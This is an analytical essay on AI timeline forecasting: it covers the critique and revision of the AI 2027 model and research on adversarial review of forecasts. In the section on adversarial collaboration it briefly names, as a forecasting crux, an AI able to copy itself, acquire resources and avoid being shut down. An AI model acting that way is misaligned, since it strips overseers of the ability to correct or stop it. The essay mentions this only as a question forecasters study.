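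A footnote in the write-up argued that growth was more likely to be superexponential because companies were releasing their models sooner after training. But if a company finishes two models 24 months apart, then releases the first after seven months and the second after one, the releases are only 18 months apart, and progress looks a third faster than it was. Shrinking delays are therefore a reason to expect slower growth than the release dates suggest. The authors removed the argument.

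The authors paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, under a scheme that rewarded people for finding errors. Fixing all the errors the two had pointed out, along with a few smaller ones the authors found themselves, moved the median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 in the time-horizon version with Lifland's parameters. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The interpolation bug accounts for nine months of the 27-month shift.

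The authors say a correction of this size is normal for the field. They mention an OpenAI forecaster who estimated that running a transformative AI would take eight to ten orders of magnitude more computation than GPT-4, an estimate Kokotajlo thought was far off. Large errors in other forecasts are a reason to distrust those forecasts too, but they don't make this one more reliable. The stronger defence is that 2027 remained a serious possibility after the corrections.

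### The argument from infinite horizons

The authors conceded almost nothing on superexponential growth itself, and now think its 45% weight was too low. Their main argument, which METR's researchers also made when they introduced the time horizon, is that an AI better than people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. Exponential growth can't reach infinity with a finite amount of effective compute, so if such an AI is possible with a finite amount, the time horizon must grow faster than exponentially at some point.

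The argument depends on measuring tasks by how long they take people. Titotal objects that a task that would take a person a thousand years sounds like something only an extraordinarily powerful AI could do, and that an infinite horizon sounds absurd. The authors reply that an AI with an infinite horizon only has to match people on whatever people can do, and may take as long as they do, so it does not need unlimited ability.

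It also depends on how success rates fall on very long tasks. In METR's logistic curve, the 80% horizon satisfies

log2(t) = (α − 1.39)/β,

which is finite for any positive β, however large the ability α becomes. To get an infinite horizon, β has to fall to zero, or the success rate has to level off above 80% instead of following a logistic curve. The authors expect one of these outcomes but allow that success might drop below 80% on extremely long tasks.

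If horizons are heading for infinity in this way, better AIs should have flatter success curves. METR's data show no clear sign of that so far, since Barry found that a single slope shared by all AIs predicted best. But those tasks took people at most about 30 hours, and the curves might flatten only on much longer tasks.

The authors support their expectation with a thought experiment about human programmers sped up 100 times. Such a programmer could make 100 attempts in the time allowed for a task. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success and the programmer could recognise a success, they would complete the task 87% of the time. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. Current AIs' attempts are far from independent, since repeated attempts at a task usually give the same result. If an AI always fails at more than a fifth of long tasks, no number of attempts will raise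 its success rate to 80%.

Even if the argument is sound, it doesn't establish when growth starts to accelerate, and the date depends on that. Growth could stay exponential until AIs can do ten years of work, then accelerate towards infinity. The authors consider this conceivable but expect acceleration to be noticeable earlier. Lifland's intuition is that acceleration becomes substantial for tasks lasting weeks to months. His estimates of how hard different doublings are imply a reduction of about 7% per doubling between hours and weeks, and 30% between weeks and years. The table applies several assumptions to the original starting point.

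| Growth of the horizon | Wait for a 10-year horizon |
|---|---|
| Exponential throughout | 73 months |
| Exponential up to one month, then 10% less time per doubling | 66 months |
| 7% less per doubling up to one month, then 30% less | 39 months |
| 10% less per doubling throughout | 37 months |

Lifland's intuitions give nearly the same date as the simple 10% rule. Most of the difference from the exponential comes from the modest acceleration at short horizons, where the argument from infinity applies least.

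For the shorter range, the authors' second argument is that long projects all require planning, dividing up the work and correcting mistakes, so an AI that improves at these skills should improve at many long tasks together. Short tasks depend more on separate pieces of specialised knowledge. Against this, titotal argues that AIs learn from examples, and there are far more tutorials for a week's work than for a year's. Nguyen and Fithian's results don't support the authors' argument, because doublings beyond 30 minutes were harder for AIs than those just below it. Nobody has comparable measurements for tasks that take months.

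### Whether a weak model is better than none

A disagreement about when people should use a model at all underlies the technical criticisms. According to titotal, a physicist wants either a strong theoretical justification or a successful test on existing data before using a model to make decisions, and this model had neither. The critique offers no alternative forecast because titotal thinks any precise forecast would encourage overconfidence. It does include six curves that someone could defend with a plausible story about which data to trust.

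| Curve for the 80% horizon | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Superexponential, 20% less time per doubling | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| The model's superexponential, with help from AI | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–2025 pace | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gradual acceleration fitted to all the data | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
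| S-curve levelling off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

Later results have ruled out the top two rows. In November 2026 the best public models had a 50% horizon of 27 hours, so their 80% horizon can't have reached 1.5 months of work. The authors liked this part of the critique and wrote that it would have fit well on their own blog.

AI Futures Project answers the general objection by arguing that people can't avoid acting on some forecast. Someone deciding whether to go to law school is betting on how long legal careers will last, even if they refuse to think about AI. AI Futures Project argues that intuition plus a flawed model is better for such decisions than intuition alone. It compares its work to military war games, which leave officers less surprised by a war even though the games can't predict one.

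Both sides recommend plans that work under extreme uncertainty, but that advice doesn't determine which plans to choose. A forecaster who gives equal probability to each of the next thousand years and one who gives substantial probability to the next five are both very uncertain, and they need different plans.

The episode is some evidence for publishing models, because a stranger could find a nine-month error in about 300 lines of code, which nobody could do with an intuition. But Lifland's intuition at first seemed better than the calculation. He had set his own median for a superhuman coder at 2030, later than either version of the model, because he expected the model to contain unknown mistakes. In December 2025 he wrote that 2030 looked closer to the truth.

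The case against publishing the model is that graphs and code can give guesses more authority than they deserve. The authors reply that they never claimed their forecast was as certain as physics, and they point out that the story went viral, not the model. They have since added a disclaimer that the forecast relies heavily on intuition, though the disclaimer would have been more useful to readers in April 2025.

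### How the authors' dates moved

The authors have revised their dates several times since. The table gives their overall medians, after any adjustments to the models' results.

| Forecast made in | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
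| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The last revision is larger than it looks because a superhuman AI researcher makes all of a company's human researchers unnecessary, as well as its programmers.

Several newspapers exaggerated the first delay by comparing the authors' most likely year from April with a median from December, as AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains. The new model did give much later dates than the old one. With Lifland's central values and superexponential growth in both, the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. AI Futures Project divides the five years roughly as follows:

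| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Computing power for experiments as a limit on research | 1 year |
| New parameter values, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |

The bug that titotal's backcast exposed caused only part of the delay in the first row. The rest came from more cautious assumptions about how much early AIs help and from including the growing difficulty of finding better algorithms. Neither titotal's equation nor the nanosecond test accounted for most of the delay, and the new model kept superexponential growth.

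The forecast dates then moved earlier again. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable quantities had progressed at about 65% of the pace in the story, a figure the two later raised to 75%. By April, according to AI Futures Project, they had shortened their estimates of the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he required for an automated coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He made this change by judgment rather than measurement, and it alone removes 1.6 doublings.

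In August the authors accepted part of the criticism of their method. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* lists two huge weaknesses of forecasts based on time horizons: nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, and people disagree strongly about superexponential growth. The authors therefore added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on the uplift that AI gives programmers.

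The simple version of the uplift method assumes that the gain, meaning uplift minus 1, doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift for an automated coder at 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. This method largely avoids the problem of infinite horizons, but it requires a reliable estimate of present uplift. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound for that figure was 1.04, which would add almost two years to the forecast.

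The largest revision followed METR's report on Anthropic in November 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take the report to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development.

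They reached this date in several ways. Simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Keeping only the runs of the existing model that matched the 1.7 figure gave a median of February 2027. The median was later when they also required the runs to match an estimated speed-up of 1.2 in May.

Selecting runs in this way is a standard method of updating, but it works poorly when the observation was very unlikely under the model. The surprise may mean that the model is wrong, in which case the few surviving runs may be wrong too. It may also mean that 1.7 is too high, since that figure depends on METR's subjective guess about AI's share of the speed-up. The authors looked for the cause of the surprise and reached no firm conclusion.

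Other forecasters agreed with the direction of the change but not its size. thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and thinks many people were reacting late to evidence that had been available for months. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects mainly to the next step, in which AI surpasses top experts at virtually all tasks. The authors give this a 35% to 65% chance of happening before 2028. Sceptics have long argued that it requires data from outside AI research, which automated researchers can't easily collect, and METR's report contains no evidence on that point.

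The April 2025 model's central paths allow a more direct check of the model than the return to 2027, which might seem to vindicate it. The table gives the 80% horizon that each path implies for November 2026, using Lifland's values.

| Curve | Code as published | Bug fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 10 hours | 6 hours |
| Superexponential | Thousands of hours | 33 hours |

Naam's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 9 hours on benchmarks in October 2026, which is close to both exponential versions. The corrected superexponential is almost four times too high, although the companies' unreleased models may account for some of the difference. The published superexponential, the curve that titotal criticised most, is hundreds of times too high. The authors returned their dates to 2027 because of evidence that AI is speeding up research, even though time horizons grew far more slowly than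 that curve had implied.

A good forecaster may revise dates in either direction. If the dates always moved later, readers could predict the next delay, and the forecaster should already have included it. The size of these revisions is more worrying. Correcting the 2025 model moved its median 27 months later, and Lifland then moved his own median for a superhuman AI researcher about three years earlier because of one report. The critique was right about most of the model's faults, but those faults were not evidence that advanced AI was far away.

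## Organised adversarial review and whether it improves forecasts

The critic titotal examined the AI 2027 model on their own initiative, worked from the published text and code, and could stop at any time. Organised review settles the target, the available material and the reviewers' obligations in advance. Its forms differ in who challenges the forecast, what they can see and what they gain by it.

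| Form | Who challenges | Access | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioned review | Experts picked by the forecaster or a publisher | Usually a draft | A fee, and their reputation if the comments appear in public |
| Red team or devil's advocate | People assigned to attack the forecast | Often everything the forecaster has | Doing the job well |
| Checklist audit | Outsiders with a list of forecasting rules | Usually the published report | Varies, and a client may pay |
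| Error bounty | Anyone | Published text and code | Payment for each error |
| Adversarial collaboration | People who hold the opposite view | Shared, since both sides choose the test | Proving their own view right |

Open Philanthropy commissioned reviews of its AI reports and published the comments, which lets readers see objections that the author didn't accept. Reviewers with wider access may have to publish less of what they find. METR, for example, saw Anthropic's internal data but had to leave out most of the evidence it found most informative.

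Review can improve a forecast by changing the forecaster's mind or by correcting a mistake. The largest studies have tested whether opponents can change each other's minds.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran this tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions up to about two years ahead, and experts on threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. They forecast individually, then exchanged arguments in teams and could earn money by persuading others.

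| Median forecast for 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction | 6% | 1% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say this is puzzling if the participants were ideal Bayesian reasoners, but less so if they were looking for evidence to confirm their views and knew that nobody could embarrass them with the outcome for decades. In support, the researchers report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the long run, and overestimated how worried others were. Making extreme forecasts only for the long run doesn't prove bias, since someone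 can sincerely expect ordinary progress for a decade and disaster later.

The format may also have been at fault. Participants who commented on the announcement recalled slow exchanges in written threads. One often waited more than a week for a reply and had forgotten the subject by the time it came. The same participant knew a dozen teammates mostly as anonymous usernames. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

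### How the tournament's forecasts scored

By September 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. The table gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred, from Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
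| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios in the rows would favour the experts by 65 to 1. But the same general improvement in language models contributed to all four, and if they count as a single surprise, the ratio is nearer 3 to 1.

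The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air, the experts by more. Experts in both fields expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which happened to be right for AI. Their better AI scores may partly reflect a general expectation of fast progress.

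Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy was almost uncorrelated with views on long-term risk. Individual forecasters in both groups did not beat two simple baselines, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The questions favoured the baselines because many concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not happen.

The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation, but even the median did not beat trend extrapolation. Bringing opponents together can provide this benefit even if nobody changes their mind.

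### An adversarial collaboration on AI risk

In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with fewer people and more contact between them. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking, partly by video call. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all experts. The researchers found them through the staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

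The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of even this small change came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

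Other answers show where the groups parted.

| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

They agreed that powerful AI was coming and nearly agreed that it might eventually do great harm. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass humans at everything, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for an AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

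The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds, and most of these had to resolve by 2030. One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find an AI able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Progress in many AI capabilities was a weak crux.

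### Why argument can leave forecasts almost unchanged

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two rational people with identical priors can't disagree about the probability of an event once their estimates are common knowledge. But *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the assumption of identical priors is doubtful in practice.

Bayes' rule shows how much a difference in priors matters. Evidence multiplies a person's odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A probability of 0.12% means odds of 1 to 832, and 20% means odds of 1 to 4. Moving a sceptic from 0.12% to 20% therefore takes a likelihood ratio of 208, or nearly eight independent pieces of evidence that each double the odds.

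One such piece of evidence would move the sceptic from 0.12% to 0.24% and the concerned person from 20% to 33%. The gap between them would grow from about 20 percentage points to 33 even though both had responded correctly to the same evidence, so a failure to converge does not prove that either is being stubborn.

Cruxes have a similar limitation. A consistent forecaster's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold after learning the answer, since otherwise they should already have changed it. Suppose a concerned person puts the risk at 25%, a sceptic puts it at 1%, and both give a warning sign a 20% chance of appearing.

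| | Sign appears | Sign does not appear |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned person's risk estimate | 45% | 20% |
| Sceptic's risk estimate | 4% | 0.25% |
| Gap in percentage points | 41 | 19.75 |

The expected gap is 0.2 × 41 + 0.8 × 19.75, which is 24 points, the same as before. An answer can narrow the gap on average only if the two people disagree about how likely the sign is. If the sceptic instead gives the sign a 5% chance, and would move to 10.5% if it appeared and 0.5% if it didn't, the concerned person expects the gap to shrink to 22.5 points and the sceptic expects about 20, because each expects the other's forecast to move towards their own. The 5% figure for the best crux is therefore less surprising than it looks, although the actual answer could move one side much further than the average suggests.

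Questions that resolve by 2030 may also have little bearing on a catastrophe decades later. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had already named slow feedback and the difficulty of finding proxies as obstacles to such forecasts. Scientists who test rival theories together have the same problem. According to *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which reports one such test, experiments on which every theory can make a prediction may concern only a peripheral part of each theory.

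The groups also disagreed about who had to prove their case. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, one reader suggested that the concerned side relies on long theoretical arguments because it predicts a break with precedent, while a sceptic can point to the past. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that the concerned side's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that its argument is wrong too.

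The tournament scores weaken that reply. Superforecasters gave low probabilities to the AI progress that then occurred, and the more accurate participants did not share a particular view of long-term risk. The scores don't support the concerned side's argument either, because both groups expected powerful AI by 2100, and rapid progress on benchmarks is compatible with that.

Misunderstanding probably played a smaller part. Rosenberg and colleagues found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well. However, a commenter noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the first point in the concerned group's own summary, which was that human survival requires many things to go right.

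### Disputes that review can settle

Adversarial collaboration has had more success in science, where opponents can often run an experiment. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects. About 34% reported that they or their opponents had changed their views, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Most found the work harder than an ordinary project but thought the results were better. These figures are probably too favourable, because the researchers contacted 87 people and nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied.

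A forecast for 2100 can't be tested with such an experiment, but parts of it can be checked now. When titotal's backcast led to the discovery of the bug in the AI 2027 code, the authors could confirm the mistake without sharing the critic's view of superexponential growth. Reviewers are most useful on points like this, where both sides would accept the same answer as soon as they saw it. These points include arithmetic, code, whether a graph matches the model behind it, and whether a source supports the number taken from it.

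Correcting such errors makes a forecast better reasoned, but not always more accurate, because two errors may have been cancelling each other out. Authors also don't always accept corrections. The Unjournal, which publishes outside evaluations of research, had reviewers evaluate the tournament report. It later used an AI model, Claude 4.5, to compare versions of the report. According to that comparison, some changes may have reflected the reviews, but the authors had not adopted several major suggestions, including more statistical inference.

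### Assigned critics and sincere ones

An organisation that lacks a dissenter can appoint one, known as a devil's advocate. The term comes from the Catholic Church, which in 1587 began assigning someone to argue against each candidate for sainthood. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, summarise earlier research in which groups with an assigned critic did better than groups that relied on expert advice without conflict.

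The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth compared assigned critics with people who seemed sincere, and describes two experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, people sat in fours, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much compensation to award in an injury case, with all of them favouring a low sum. The messages they saw were scripted. In some groups, one member argued for a high sum, using the same arguments whether they were presented as a sincere opinion or as a response to the experimenter's request for a devil's advocate.

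Participants who faced a dissenter who seemed sincere had more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of further reasons for their original position.

The second experiment used a management problem to compare a dissenter who had not been assigned a position with three kinds of devil's advocate. One advocate kept their real opinion hidden, one was known to disagree with the assigned position, and one was known to believe it. Only the unassigned dissenter led participants to produce significantly more or better solutions, even though the advocate who believed the position held the same opinion and used the same words. Nemeth suggests that people treat a role-player differently because they know they can't change that person's mind.

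Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, found a similar difference when they studied 201 employees and managers, rather than students, in groups of three. People tend to look for information that supports the option they already favour. Groups whose members really disagreed resisted this tendency better than groups with an assigned devil's advocate.

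None of these experiments measured forecast accuracy. Nemeth's scripts also kept the content of the criticism constant, so they tested how an audience reacts to a critic but not what a critic might discover. An assigned reviewer can still find real bugs. Sincerity probably matters more when the objection concerns judgment, such as the weight given to superexponential growth, and the forecaster has to be willing to consider it.

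It may also matter whether the critic offers an alternative. In dialectical inquiry, the critic attacks a plan and proposes a rival one, whereas a devil's advocate only attacks. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, compared the two methods in 25 groups working on a complex planning task. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to finish their plans. This is weak evidence because there were so few groups, but it gives some support to critics like titotal who find fault with a forecast and decline to make their own.

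### Auditing a forecast with a checklist

In an audit, the critic checks a forecast against a fixed list of rules instead of relying on their own sense of what matters. J. Scott Armstrong, a marketing professor, led a project in which 40 specialists wrote 140 principles of forecasting and 123 specialists reviewed them. In 2008 he and two co-authors applied the principles to forecasts that the United States government had commissioned before deciding whether to list polar bears as a threatened species.

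The auditors rated two of nine reports on a scale from −2 to +2, first independently and then in rounds of discussion until they agreed. One report covered polar bears everywhere and the other covered the Southern Beaufort Sea, north of Alaska. Armstrong, Green and Soon (2008), in *Polar Bear Population Forecasts*, give these totals:

| Principles | Worldwide report | Southern Beaufort Sea report |
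|---|---|---|
| Properly applied | 17 | 10 |
| Apparently contravened | 32 | 19 |
| Clearly contravened | 41 | 61 |
| Impossible to rate from the report | 26 | 15 |
| Total relevant | 116 | 105 |

The auditors concluded that the forecasts were unscientific and of no use to decision-makers. The researchers they had audited replied in *Rebuttal of "Polar bear population forecasts"* (Amstrup, Caswell and colleagues, 2009) that every claim in the audit was wrong or misleading. They wrote that the auditors misunderstood the Arctic, polar bears and the statistical methods, and that the audit's principles were too ambiguous and subjective for auditing science. They also objected, in a passage quoted in Hot Topic's *Bear necessities* (2009), that anyone can draw up principles and then criticise others for violating them.

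The objection to the scoring is sound. Armstrong and his co-authors admit that many ratings were subjective, and a score of 15% gives a minor omission the same weight as a fatal one. The score also doesn't measure how far the forecast would move if the researchers had followed the rules, which a sensitivity analysis would. But the audit contains specific criticisms that don't depend on the score. The auditors point out that one report relied on a single expert's judgment and the other on five years of data. They also found that the worldwide report's summary predicted the loss of two-thirds of all polar bears by mid-century, while one of its models gave a 17% decline. Other specialists can examine each point without accepting all 140 principles.

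The two sides never worked together. The auditors asked the researchers for missing information and comments, but the researchers declined to provide either. Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Polar Bear-Climate Connection Supported by New Study* (2009) notes that the auditors were two economists and a physicist, none of them a biologist or climate scientist. The government listed the species in May 2008, months before the audit appeared in a journal.

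One principle that is particularly important for technology forecasts is to be conservative when uncertainty is high, by moving the forecast towards no change or towards a trend that has lasted much longer than the forecast period. For AI, these two options give very different results. The time-horizon record since 2019 is about four times as long as the 22-month forecast in the running example, so it arguably qualifies as such a trend. The faster pace since 2024 has lasted only about one and a half times as long as the forecast. An auditor could therefore object to the 3.6-month doubling time while accepting exponential growth.

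### Which forecasts attract critics

Critics tend to choose visible targets. Armstrong and his co-authors selected the worldwide polar bear report because the press had discussed it widely, and critics examined the AI 2027 model after a story based on it reached a huge audience. Forecasts that little will change rarely become famous, so their errors can persist for years. Energy modellers, for example, underestimated the fall in solar costs for a decade.

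Uneven scrutiny can bias an unbiased forecast. Suppose a model contains ten errors that each shift the forecast date by three months, five making it too early and five too late. Critics who think the date is too early find four of the errors that make it too early and only one that makes it too late. Correcting these five errors moves the date nine months later, although the original ten cancelled out. A bounty that pays equally for errors in both directions reduces this problem only if people who expect early dates also take part.

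Money and recruitment can also bias a review. The State of Alaska first hired Armstrong and his co-authors as consultants, paying them $9,998 to assess the polar bear forecasts. They disclosed the payment and did the later work without funding, but the state had chosen the subject.

Reviewers may also share the author's outlook, in which case ten of them provide little more information than one. About 42% of the experts in the 2022 tournament had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A commenter suspected that experts willing to spend months on such a tournament are unusually open to unorthodox ideas. In the 2023 collaboration, one of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its members' own peers would change their minds. The researchers think participants would mostly take this as a sign of new evidence, but it means that a reviewer's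 opinion depends partly on other people's.

Opposing sides can also miss the same source of error. In a public survey for the tournament, asking for the risk of extinction as odds instead of a percentage lowered the answers by about six orders of magnitude. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on experts and superforecasters, but admitted that the team had thought little about this problem when designing the tournament. Two sides arguing over estimates of 0.12% and 20% would probably not discover that the form of the question had influenced both.

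### AI systems as critics

AI critics could help with uneven scrutiny because they cost little enough to run on forecasts that no human would bother to attack. Researchers have begun to test them on related tasks. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) compares AI debate with advice from a single AI that argues for the correct answer half the time. Human judges with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 and climate change assessed factual claims on those subjects. Researchers can check such claims immediately, which makes them easier to study than forecasts.

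In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (June 2026), Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used language models to organise a dispute between psychologists. People tend to overestimate the share of minority faces in a display, and the two sides disagreed about whether the overestimate is larger when the faces belong to a minority in the viewer's own community. The models extracted each side's claims, identified the central disagreements and drafted experiments, which the researchers then refined and ran. The two sides' confidence in the main hypotheses converged after they saw the results. The study did not compare this process with an ordinary adversarial collaboration, so the experiments, rather than the models' help, may explain most of the convergence.

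Neither study measures whether criticism from an AI makes a forecast more accurate. A direct test would give forecasters an AI's objections to half of their forecasts, chosen at random, and compare the errors in the two halves once the outcomes are known. The questions would have to resolve after the AI's training ended, since otherwise its training data might contain the answers.
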